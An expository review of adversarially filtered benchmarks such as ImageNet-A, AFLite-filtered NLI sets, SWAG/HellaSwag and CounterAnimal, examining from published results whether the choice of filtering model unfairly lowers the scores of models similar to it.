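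In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025) generated 12,000 sets of an easy, a medium and a hard image, such as a dog that is more hidden in each one. They checked whether a model that was right on a harder image was also right on the easier ones. This held for roughly 80 to 90% of the sets for most models, whether trained on ImageNet or on captioned images from the web. The figure overstates the agreement somewhat, because a model that gets all three images right, or all three wrong, also counts as following the order. The result supports the idea that much of what makes an image hard is common to many models.

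### Differences between models of equal accuracy

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, found evidence for the other source of overlap. They compared each of 82 models with a base ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy. For the main comparison, they kept only models with 74 to 78% accuracy so that differences in quality would not confuse the result. They then measured the share of photos that only one of the two models got right. This share grew as the second model's training differed more from the base model's.

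The table below gives their counts for five models. The last two columns apply the formulas above to these counts, as if the base ResNet-50 had filtered ImageNet's validation photos on a single try.

| Model compared with the base ResNet-50 | Only one of the two right | Score on the base model's errors | Share of its own errors that filtering hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again | 8.5% | 17% | 18% |
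| DenseNet-121 | 10.8% | 21% | 24% |
| SimCLR, which first learns from photos without labels | 12.8% | 25% | 28% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K | 14.7% | 27% | 33% |
| ALIGN, trained on web images with captions | 23.0% | 47% | 49% |

These models are within about two points of each other on the full validation set, but after filtering, their scores would range from 17% to 47%. The last column also shows what the base ResNet-50 would score if the model in that row did the filtering. If ALIGN did the filtering, for example, it and the ResNet-50 would swap scores.

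A DenseNet-121 scores only slightly higher than a retrained ResNet-50, which agrees with what Meding and colleagues found. A vision transformer trained on the same photos gains another six points. The largest gain is ALIGN's, and both its training data and its training method differ from the ResNet-50's. These results suggest that filtering with one model lowers the scores of models with similar training at least as much as the scores of models with a similar design.

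Filtering with a ResNet-50 would also remove about half of the images ALIGN gets wrong, and the removed images may not be a random sample of its mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP, which like ALIGN was trained on images with text, did relatively well on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did relatively well on animals and other natural subjects. A ResNet-50 filter would therefore tend to remove the nature photos that a model like CLIP gets wrong.

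None of these percentages predicts a score on ImageNet-A, because its photos come from a different pool and its filter required much more than a single wrong answer. Observers in the study by Meding and colleagues more often saw several kinds of object in the "impossible" photos. The people who made the final selection for ImageNet-A left out photos that showed more than one of the classes, so the hard photos there may be hard for other reasons.

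### What a retrained ResNet-50 shows

The filter networks' score of zero doesn't measure how hard ImageNet-A's photos are. A new network with the same design is more informative because it played no part in choosing them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-1K, and it classified 2.17% of the 7,500 photos correctly, or about 163.

The new network failed on almost 98% of the photos. If the original failures had been accidents of one set of weights, it would have scored close to its accuracy on the whole pool. Almost all of the difficulty for a ResNet-50 must therefore come from things that retraining doesn't change, which are the design, the training data, or features of the photos that make them hard for most classifiers. This is one network from one training run, but the failure rate is so high that a few points of variation between runs would not change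 the conclusion.

The retrained network in the table above would get 17% of another ResNet-50's errors right, eight times its score on ImageNet-A. The strictness of the ImageNet-A filter probably explains much of the gap. If a single wrong answer is enough to include a photo, the test set will contain many photos that the first network nearly got right, and a second network will get some of these right. The ImageNet-A filter removed most of these near misses, and with them most errors due to one network's particular weights. A higher proportion of the remaining photos may therefore be ones that ResNet-50s consistently get wrong because of their design or training.

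Other experiments with the same network design suggest how much training data matters. Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large scene dataset, hoping it would learn different features and make different errors. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, it scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A, slightly worse than the network without this extra training. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the remaining photos below 2%. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many photos as ImageNet-1K, raised the score to 11.41%, though the network still misclassified most of the photos. Because the design was the same in each case, at least nine points of the original failure were due to the training data.

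DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%, almost exactly the same as the retrained ResNet-50, so it gained no advantage even though no DenseNet was among the filter networks. But the two designs make many of the same errors on ordinary photos, so comparing them is a weak test of whether the filter is unfair to ResNets.

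## Do ResNets do worse on ImageNet-A than other designs of equal strength?

Comparing models that differ from each other more than ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 do is a better test of whether the filter disadvantages ResNets. If it does, ResNets should score lower on ImageNet-A than other models that do equally well on ordinary ImageNet photos.

### The case for a weakness shared by all designs

Hendrycks and colleagues report ImageNet-A scores for 27 networks that played no part in the filtering. The table gives a selection.

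| Model | Design | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | early convolutional network | 1.77% |
| VGG-19 | plain convolutional network, older than the ResNet | 2.11% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | the same, with values rescaled between layers | 2.95% |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional network | 2.16% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet | 1.15% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | ResNet | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet | 6.05% |
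| ResNeXt-50 | ResNet with convolutions split into parallel groups | 4.81% |
| Res2Net-50 | ResNet with blocks that combine several scales | 14.59% |
| DeiT-small | vision transformer | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | larger vision transformer | 28.2% |

DeiT is a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K. To make up for the small amount of data, its training relies on heavy data augmentation, which randomly alters the training photos to add variety.

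Even DeiT-base, the best of the 27 models, misclassified more than 70% of the photos. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a weakness shared by all the designs. They contrast the photos with pixel-level adversarial examples, which earlier research found to transfer mostly between models in the same architecture family.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested vision transformers and ResNets on both deliberately altered photos and ImageNet-A. Pixel changes computed to fool a transformer, of at most one level of grey each, lowered the accuracy of ResNets by only 0.7 to 2.5 points. Changes computed to fool ResNets lowered the accuracy of transformers even less. Yet the transformers had trouble with ImageNet-A, just as the ResNets did, so peculiarities of the ResNet can't be the only reason the ImageNet-A photos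 are hard.

Even if all the networks share a weakness, ResNets could still have an extra disadvantage. Scores in the table range from 1% to 28%, but the networks differ in size, training and general quality as well as in design. Res2Net-50 keeps the overall layout of a ResNet-50 and scores almost seven times as high, so belonging to the ResNet family doesn't by itself lead to a very low score. Detecting a disadvantage specific to ResNets requires comparing models that are otherwise equally good.

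### Weaker networks that score higher

VGG-19 with batch normalisation beat the retrained ResNet-50 by 0.78 percentage points, or nearly 60 photos. VGG networks are generally less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary photos, so this result is consistent with a penalty on ResNets. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't report either network's accuracy on ordinary photos, and VGG-19 without batch normalisation scored slightly below the ResNet-50. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is far less accurate than a ResNet-18 on ordinary photos but scored higher on ImageNet-A, by 1.77% to 1.15%.

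All these scores are close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes. At this level, a large difference in ability may change the score by only a fraction of a point, and small quirks of training can reverse the ranking of two models.

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) made a more controlled comparison in *Robust ART*. They trained 49 designs for 100 epochs (passes through the training photos) with the same light augmentation. Only the optimiser, the rule for updating a model's weights, differed, because transformers fail to train with the one that most convolutional networks use. They also tested the models on ImageNet-C, the set of artificially corrupted photos, which was built without adversarial filtering. The table shows the ImageNet-C score as 100 minus the mean corruption error, an average error measured relative to AlexNet's, so higher is better.

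| Model and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, common recipe | 76.3% | 41.4 | 2.1% |
| ViT-B/16, common recipe | 66.7% | 30.0 | 3.9% |
| ViT-B/16, recipe designed for transformers | 75.1% | 41.5 | 6.5% |

With the common recipe, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was almost ten points worse than the ResNet-50 on ordinary photos and more than eleven points worse on corrupted ones, but it was better on ImageNet-A. A filter that removed the photos the ResNet-50 classified correctly can explain this reversal, but a general difference in quality can't.

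Trained with the recipe designed for transformers, ViT-B/16 scored almost as high as the ResNet-50 on ordinary and corrupted photos and three times as high on ImageNet-A. But the two models differ in more than design. The recipe includes much stronger augmentation, which also raises a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A, and ViT-B/16 is more than three times as large, with about 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to the ResNet-50's 25 million.

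Larger ResNets did well in the same study. The five best designs on ImageNet-A were, in order, Swin-B, ResNeXt-101, Swin-S, RegNetX-6400M and ResNet-152. The two Swins are transformers, and the other three are convolutional. Swin-B rose from fifth on ordinary photos to first on ImageNet-A, while ResNeXt-101 fell from first to second and ResNet-152 from fourth to fifth. Any penalty for these larger ResNet-type networks is too small to change the order much.

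### DeiT against ResNets of similar accuracy

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had compared small convolutional networks (CNNs) with much larger transformers that were trained differently. They trained ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and DeiT-small (about 22 million) for 100 epochs each. The two models scored 76.9% and 76.8% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A ResNet-50 scored 3.2% and DeiT-small scored 12.2%.

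Bai and colleagues then tried to close the gap by borrowing parts of the transformer's training. A smoother learning-rate schedule raised the ResNet-50's score to 3.3%, and the transformer's optimiser lowered it to 3.1%. Augmentation helped more. The best combination raised the ResNet-50's score to 6.3%, still 5.9 points behind DeiT-small.

They also compared the models on ImageNet-C and on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each photo but keeps the shapes. Neither set was filtered using a ResNet's errors, but DeiT-small still beat the best ResNet-50 by 4.3 points of mean corruption error on ImageNet-C and 2.2 points of accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet. At least part of its lead on ImageNet-A may therefore come from a real advantage on unfamiliar images.

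Subtracting these leads from 5.9 would not give the filter's effect. Mean corruption error isn't a percentage of photos, so a point of it isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy. Accuracy points also mean different things on different tests. DeiT-small scored nearly twice as much as the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A but only 1.2 times as much on Stylized-ImageNet, so the gap between the two leads is wider in relative terms than in raw points.

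More fundamentally, the tests require different abilities. The comparison would isolate the filter's effect only if, without filtering, DeiT-small would lead by the same amount on every test, and there is no reason to expect that. A transformer could be slightly better than a ResNet at ignoring texture and much better at finding a half-hidden lizard.

Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 epochs of training. This time the ResNet-50 was 1.8 points behind DeiT-small on ordinary photos, so they used deeper ResNets to match the transformers' accuracy. The table lists the 100-epoch pair first, followed by these pairs.

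| Model | Epochs | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ResNet-50 | 100 | 75.7% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-small | 100 | 76.8% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 48.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 | 80.2% | 17.6% | 11.9% | 45.8 |
| DeiT-small | 300 | 79.9% | 19.2% | 15.1% | 42.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 300 | 82.1% | 23.8% | 13.6% | 40.8 |
| DeiT-base | 300 | 81.8% | 27.9% | 17.9% | 38.0 |

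The pattern seen with ResNet-50 reverses for the deeper ResNets. DeiT-small's score is 1.09 times that of ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A and 1.27 times on Stylized-ImageNet. For DeiT-base and ResNet-200, the ratios are 1.17 and 1.32. The transformers' relative lead is smaller on ImageNet-A than on Stylized-ImageNet, so these pairs show no sign of a penalty on ResNets in general. Perhaps the filter mainly hurts ResNet-50 and networks very close to it, while deeper ResNets correctly classify many of the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. But the deeper ResNets also had an advantage in size, since ResNet-101 has about twice as many parameters as DeiT-small.

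Bai and colleagues also trained one model to imitate the outputs of another. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-small scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-small that learned from a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%, more than twice its teacher's score. They took these results as evidence that the transformer's advantage comes from its design rather than its training. The student transformer also beat its teacher on both unfiltered sets, so part of the advantage is probably real. But the experiment can't separate a real advantage from the effect of a filter that is unfair to ResNets, because both would depend on the student's design rather than on its teacher.

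### Larger inputs

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, consider any comparison between ResNets and other designs on ImageNet-A unfair, because its photos were selected to produce low accuracy on ResNets. They add that changing how the photos are prepared at test time is enough to weaken the filter's effect considerably.

Their example is BiT-R50x1, a variant of ResNet-50 pretrained on the full ImageNet collection. With the usual preparation, which shrinks each photo and cuts out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels, it scored 10.97% on ImageNet-A. With the preparation recommended for this model, and without retraining, it scored 26.89% and overtook ViT-B/16, which scored 23.31%. The paper's text gives BiT's score as 38.98% instead, which is its score on another test set, ImageNet-R.

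The recommended preparation also enlarges the input. The configuration file for BiT-R50x1 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, sets the input size to 448 by 448 pixels, which is four times as many pixels as before. The crop also keeps the photo's full height or width, whichever is shorter, and the pixel values may be scaled differently. The model's accuracy on ordinary photos rose too, from 74.03% to 80.05%. The usual preparation had evidently lowered its accuracy on all kinds of photos, so 10.97% was too low a starting point.

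Still, the gain on ImageNet-A was far larger than on ordinary photos, which could mean that the change undid some of the filter's effect. But other designs make similar gains with larger inputs. Pinto and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned at 384 by 384 pixels, and Wang, Bai and colleagues tested several networks at 224 and 320 pixels in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022).

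| Model | Type | Input sizes | Smaller input | Larger input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | ResNet | 224 and 448 | 10.97% | 26.89% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 224 and 384 | 23.31% | 33.63% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 224 and 384 | 49.88% | 62.20% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 224 and 384 | 52.63% | 63.25% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet | 224 and 320 | 7.0% | 15.5% |
| DeiT-small | transformer | 224 and 320 | 19.9% | 23.6% |

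With larger inputs, Swin-B gained more than 12 points on ImageNet-A but only 1.5 on ordinary photos. Swin-B is not a ResNet at either input size, so larger inputs must help on ImageNet-A for some reason other than making a model less like the ResNet used to select the photos. Wang and colleagues suggest the reason is that many objects in ImageNet-A are small.

The table also shows that BiT had a larger input than the ViT-B/16 it beat, so that comparison isn't fair. The version of ViT-B/16 fine-tuned at 384 pixels is a closer match. It scores 79.43% on ImageNet to BiT's 80.05%, and the two are also within two points on ImageNetV2 and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes. BiT is ten points ahead on a set of sketches but 6.7 points behind on ImageNet-A. This again looks like a disadvantage for a ResNet-50 on the photos that other ResNet-50s failed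 on, though ViT-B/16 is a much larger model and had extra training at the larger input size.

### Convolution outside the ResNet family

The filter does not seem to be unfair to all convolutional networks, because ConvNeXt does about as well on ImageNet-A as a similar-sized transformer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers, but not self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different image patches. Pinto and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-B with Swin-B, a transformer with almost the same number of parameters. Without pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, ConvNeXt-B scored 83.73% on ordinary photos and 35.79% on ImageNet-A, while Swin-B scored 83.08% and 34.39%.

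Convolution itself therefore doesn't explain why ResNets do worse on ImageNet-A. Comparing ConvNeXt-B with Swin-B doesn't completely exclude a small effect, because ConvNeXt-B led by more on unfiltered sets (4.5 points on ImageNet-R and 5.7 on sketches) than on ImageNet-A. Swin-B is also unusually similar to convolutional networks for a transformer, since its windows make it combine information from neighbouring parts of the image first.

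Wang and colleagues changed the ResNet step by step to find out which parts of the transformer's design matter. Their "Robust-ResNets" differ from ordinary ResNets in three main ways. They first cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as a vision transformer does. They use much wider convolution filters, up to 11 by 11 positions instead of 3 by 3. They also omit most of the steps that rescale or transform values between convolutions. Wang and colleagues trained all the networks with the recipe for DeiT, so that any differences would come from the design.

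The four Robust-ResNets had between 79.0% and 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as DeiT-small's 79.8%. All four did better than DeiT-small on ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet, ImageNet-R and sketches, but worse on ImageNet-A.

| Model | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet-A at 224 pixels | ImageNet-A at 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 27.7% | 7.0% | 15.5% |
| Robust-ResNets (range of four) | 45.9–48.7% | 32.8–35.2% | 11.8–14.0% | 19.0–22.3% |
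| DeiT-small | 41.9% | 29.1% | 19.9% | 23.6% |

In this comparison, the convolutional networks lead on four unfiltered sets but trail by 6 to 8 points on the one set filtered using ResNets. This reversal is stronger evidence than the comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which the transformer led on every test and only the size of its lead varied.

At 320 pixels, the deficit shrinks to between 1.3 and 4.6 points, which fits three possible explanations. Convolutional networks may have more trouble with small objects than transformers do, in which case their low scores at 224 pixels reflect a real weakness. Alternatively, the filter may have selected photos on which convolutional networks fail specifically at 224 pixels. The filter networks probably received inputs of that size, as is standard for a ResNet-50, so a larger input would take a similar network further from the conditions under which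 they failed. Finally, DeiT-small may have gained less from the larger input because it learned its position embeddings for a fixed grid of patches, and a larger image has more patches.

### Training methods and training data

Changing how a model is trained can affect its score as much as changing its design. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several kinds of data augmentation on ResNet-50s, which scored 2.17% without them. CutMix, which pastes part of one training photo onto another and mixes their labels, helped most, raising the score to 7.3%. Mixup, which blends two whole photos, raised it to 6.6%, and Cutout, which hides part of each photo, to 4.4%. Training on photos with the textures of artworks, which helps a lot with artificial corruptions, added only 0.13 points. Training on pixel-level adversarial examples lowered the score to 1.68%.

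DeiT's training includes both CutMix and Mixup, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that Mixup might explain DeiT-small's lead over the Res2Net-50. But Mixup can't explain all of DeiT-small's lead over ResNet-50. When Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe, it scored 8.8%, against 19.2% for DeiT-small. The recipe therefore accounts for about 6.6 of the roughly 17 points between an ordinary ResNet-50 and DeiT-small. The other 10 or so must come from the design, any unfairness in the filter, and DeiT-small's somewhat better accuracy on ordinary photos.

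Extra training data has larger effects, which vary with the design. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, pretraining on the full ImageNet collection raised the ImageNet-A score of a ResNet-50 from 2.1% to 8.1% and that of ViT-B/16 from 3.9% to 23.1%. The ResNet therefore trails by much more when both models are pretrained this way than when both are trained only on ImageNet-1K. The filter is probably not the main reason, because on ImageNet-C, too, the transformer's score rose by 20 points and the ResNet-50's by only about one.

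Bhojanapalli and colleagues, by contrast, found that vision transformers outperformed ResNets on ImageNet-A only when both had pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million photos. With less data, the transformers had no advantage, even though the test photos were chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. They still warn that this selection may make the photos harder for ResNets. Their ResNets were BiT models, which Pinto and colleagues' results show are very sensitive to input size. A difference in input size may therefore explain why Tang and colleagues found the transformer ahead even without pretraining.

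Model size also affects the score, though less than training data does. Going from 50 to 152 layers raised a ResNet's score from 2.17% to 6.05% in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, and DeiT-base scored nine points higher than DeiT-small.

### Why equal ImageNet accuracy isn't equal strength

Most of these comparisons treat two models as equally strong if they have the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos. That accuracy is a poor guide to performance on the photos ImageNet-A came from. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 1.8 points on ordinary photos and by almost 17 on ImageNet-A. Swin-B gained 1.7 and 15.5 points. Neither model is a ResNet, so two models can have the same accuracy on ImageNet and very different accuracy on ImageNet-A for reasons unrelated to ResNets.

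None of these studies measured the models' accuracy on the unfiltered candidate pool or how often they made the same errors as the filter model. A ResNet-50 could score lower than DeiT-small on ImageNet-A because it would have scored lower by the same margin on that pool, or because the filter removed the photos that the ResNet-50 classified correctly.

The comparisons show that ImageNet-A is hard for more than one family of models and that convolutional networks can match transformers on it. ResNet-50 and its closest relatives are probably at some disadvantage. ViT-B/16 beat a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A despite doing worse on both ordinary and corrupted photos, and the Robust-ResNets scored below DeiT-small only on ImageNet-A. A weakness with small objects could explain part of both results, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown. Measuring it would require filtering the same pool of photos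 with different models.

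## What happens when the filtering model is changed

Hendrycks and colleagues used only ResNet-50s to filter ImageNet-A, so it can't be used to compare filter models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison with text in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models in turn as filters.

### How AFLite works

Phang and colleagues used AFLite, the milder filter from language research. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the algorithm for a set of commonsense questions.

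The procedure first fine-tunes the filter model on a small part of the data, then removes that part from the dataset. For WinoGrande, this was 6,000 of 53,000 questions. The filter model then turns each remaining example into a list of numbers, called its features, and the rest of the procedure uses only these features.

In each round, simple classifiers train on the features of different random parts of the data and predict the labels of the rest. Phang and colleagues used 64 classifiers per round. An example's predictability score is the share of correct predictions among those from classifiers that did not train on it:

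$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for example } i}{\text{all predictions for example } i}$$

In each round, AFLite removes examples with a predictability score of at least 0.75, or another chosen threshold, starting with the most predictable and stopping at a fixed number. It then trains new classifiers on the remaining examples and repeats the process until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

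The classifiers are weak, so they succeed only when the filter model's features already separate the classes well. Repeating the process makes the filter stricter. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, the language model RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a dataset filtered by a single model in one pass, but 62.6% on a dataset of the same size filtered by the full procedure.

### Eighteen filters on four datasets

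Phang and colleagues chose four English datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. All 18 models were transformers. Their accuracy on MNLI ranged from 60.2%, for a small model pretrained on a million words, to 90.8%, for a large DeBERTa model.

AFLite normally filters a dataset before the split into training and test questions, so models also train on fewer and harder examples. Phang and colleagues wanted to know only what filtering does to a test set. In each round, they used the same weak classifiers to predict the test questions and removed every question that reached the threshold, but they never trained a classifier on test questions. Most filters removed more than half of the test questions in the first round.

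They then trained separate copies of all 18 models on the full training data and scored every model on every filtered test set. The results are averages over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger filters produced harder tests for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after the strongest DeBERTa had filtered it, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%. Scores on the two commonsense tests also fell, though most stayed far above chance.

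The weakest models were a partial exception, since they did slightly better on three of the datasets as the filters got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter keeps the questions that break these rules, so other weak models score below chance on them. A strong filter removes many of these questions because a strong model can answer them.

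The ranking of the models also changed from filter to filter, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues caution that some of this is expected, because a strong filter leaves a larger share of questions that every model can only guess at. Scores on MNLI then fall between about 35 and 45%, close enough that a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

Almost every model fell in rank on test sets filtered with its own pretrained base, meaning the weights it was fine-tuned from. Most fell by several places, and none rose. The only models that didn't fall were already ranked last. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because randomly shuffling the ranking would have raised models in the lower half on average.

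*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* gives exact scores for a smaller experiment with three filters on SNLI. ESIM, the weakest of the three, is an older, non-transformer design.

| Model tested | No filter | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

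RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points without a filter, 4.2 with ESIM as the filter, 5.6 with RoBERTa and 9.6 with BERT. Each model therefore did worse relative to the other on the set it had filtered itself, although RoBERTa still led on its own. The models in this experiment were also trained on filtered data, so part of each drop in score comes from having less to learn from.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in tests that people write to defeat a model. In two of the three rounds of one such dataset, ANLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. On those rounds, most models scored near chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it.

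These results apply only partly to ImageNet-A. A model that shares the filter's errors is penalized whether the test items are sentences or photos, but the size of the penalty may differ. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on its own filtered set, the filter and the tested model had started from identical pretrained weights. A retrained ResNet-50 shares only its design and training data with the networks that selected the ImageNet-A photos, so its penalty should be smaller. All 18 language models were transformers, so the study did not test how a filter of one design affects models of another.

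The caution about noise applies to ImageNet-A with more force, since many ordinary convolutional networks score close to chance on it.

### SWAG and the arrival of BERT

A filter can also be too weak to remove the shortcuts it was meant to remove. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a test in which a model reads a video caption and chooses the most likely continuation from four endings. Usually one ending is the real next caption and a language model wrote the other three. The language model wrote 1,023 endings for each caption, and the filter selected the ones it had trouble telling from real endings, so it was choosing the wrong answers rather than the questions.

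The filter combined four simple classifiers that used stylistic features, such as an ending's length and its common words. The best model in the paper scored 59.2% on the finished test, compared with 88% for people. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle clues probably remained because the filter considered only style.

BERT appeared two months later and soon scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the four endings, without the caption they were supposed to continue. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, higher than the best model in the original paper had scored with the caption and unshuffled endings. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written endings from clues that the simple filter had missed.

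Zellers and colleagues then made BERT-Large the filter. Its accuracy never fell below about 75% with endings from SWAG's original language model, because the pool didn't contain enough convincing wrong answers. Its accuracy fell below 30% with endings from GPT, a better language model. The candidate pool therefore affects how hard a filtered test can get, as does the filter.

The new test, HellaSwag, has 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles. People answered 95.6% correctly. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, and SWAG's former leader scored 33.3%. BERT-Large had the best score of any model even though it had been used to filter the questions, apparently because it was so much stronger than the others.

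Human checking also undid some of the filtering. BERT-Large scored 25.5% on the caption questions before people replaced wrong endings that sounded realistic, and 51.7% on the caption questions in the finished test.

HellaSwag also swaps filters directly. On the how-to questions, before any human checking, BERT-Large scored about 41% when it was the filter and 63% when the filter was BERT-Base, a version about a third of its size. The 22-point difference combines the penalty for being the filter with the effect of using a stronger filter, which this experiment can't separate.

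ImageNet-A has no machine-written answers, so a classifier can't use the shortcut that BERT used. But its filter, a ResNet-50, was also a fairly modest model, and a newer classifier could do well by using regularities that the ResNet-50 never learned, even if they have little to do with recognising the object.

### AFLite on ImageNet

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* used features from EfficientNet-B7 to reduce ImageNet to its least predictable 40%. It then trained and tested models from two architecture families on the remaining images. For comparison, it also trained them on a random 40% of ImageNet.

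| Model | Full ImageNet | Trained on a random 40% | Filtered ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1% | 70.1% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

Filtering may have slightly penalized EfficientNets, the filter's own family, relative to ResNets. ResNets lost more points between the full and the filtered dataset (27 to 32, against 21 to 26 for EfficientNets), but they also lost more when they had less training data, so the random 40% is a better baseline. ResNet-101 was half a point ahead of EfficientNet-B0 on that baseline and two points ahead after filtering, and ResNet-152's lead grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Differences of this size could come from chance in training, and with only one filter, there is no second ranking to compare.

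### Two filters on the same animal photos

The CounterAnimal photos provide more direct evidence. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that most image robustness tests target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, so CLIP models may look robust on them simply because their weaknesses are different.

Wang and colleagues collected animal photos from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones by hand and labelled each photo's background. They then tested one CLIP model on the photos, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. For each class of animal, they called the background where this model did best "easy" and the one where it did worst "hard". For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. They kept the classes where accuracy on the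 two backgrounds differed by more than five percentage points, which left 45 classes and about 13,000 photos.

This filter is much milder than ImageNet-A's because it selects whole groups of photos. A photo of a polar bear on grass stays in the test whether or not the filter model recognised the bear.

The filter model, itself a CLIP model, was 30 points less accurate on the hard photos than on the easy ones. Other CLIP models also lost accuracy, so the difficulty transferred to them, but most models trained on ImageNet lost less. Taken alone, this result suggests that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP.

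Wang and colleagues then repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet instead of the CLIP model. The table shows how many points each model lost from the easy photos to the hard ones under each filter.

| Model | Training | Drop with the CLIP filter | Drop with the ResNet-50 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (the CLIP filter) | LAION-400M captions | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M captions | 20.9 | 20.5 |
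| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captions | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's captions | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 (the second filter) | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Changing the filter reversed the order of the two filter models, as expected from the selection, and also changed the comparison between training methods. With the CLIP filter, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 6.5 to 11 points less than the two CLIP models of the same design. With the ResNet-50 filter, its loss was between theirs. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different misleading associations. For bramblings, a kind of finch, the hard background was sky with the CLIP filter and water with the ResNet-50 filter.

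In these results, a model's drop depended more on whether its training resembled the filter's than on whether its design did, so the ResNet filter was not especially unfair to ResNets as a group. When the ResNet-50 replaced the CLIP model as the filter, its own drop grew by 12.4 points. The drops of three other ImageNet-trained ResNets grew by 5.6 to 9.3 points, about as much as those of four ImageNet-trained vision transformers, which grew by 7.4 to 8.6. The drop of the ResNet-50 trained on OpenAI's captions shrank by five points, even though it has nearly the same design as the new filter.

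The same may not hold for ImageNet-A, whose filter could pick out individual photos on which a particular model design fails. CounterAnimal's filter can't do this because it selects groups of photos by background. CounterAnimal also excludes photos in which the animal is mostly hidden or doesn't fill most of the picture, so if ResNets have particular trouble with small objects, results on CounterAnimal would barely show it.

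The filter model's score can also depend on how it is run. Wang and colleagues originally gave CLIP the text "A photo of" followed by each class name. When they averaged over 80 wordings instead, the CLIP filter's drop on the original selection shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They concluded that the selection had mainly overfitted to the wording rather than to that trained model.

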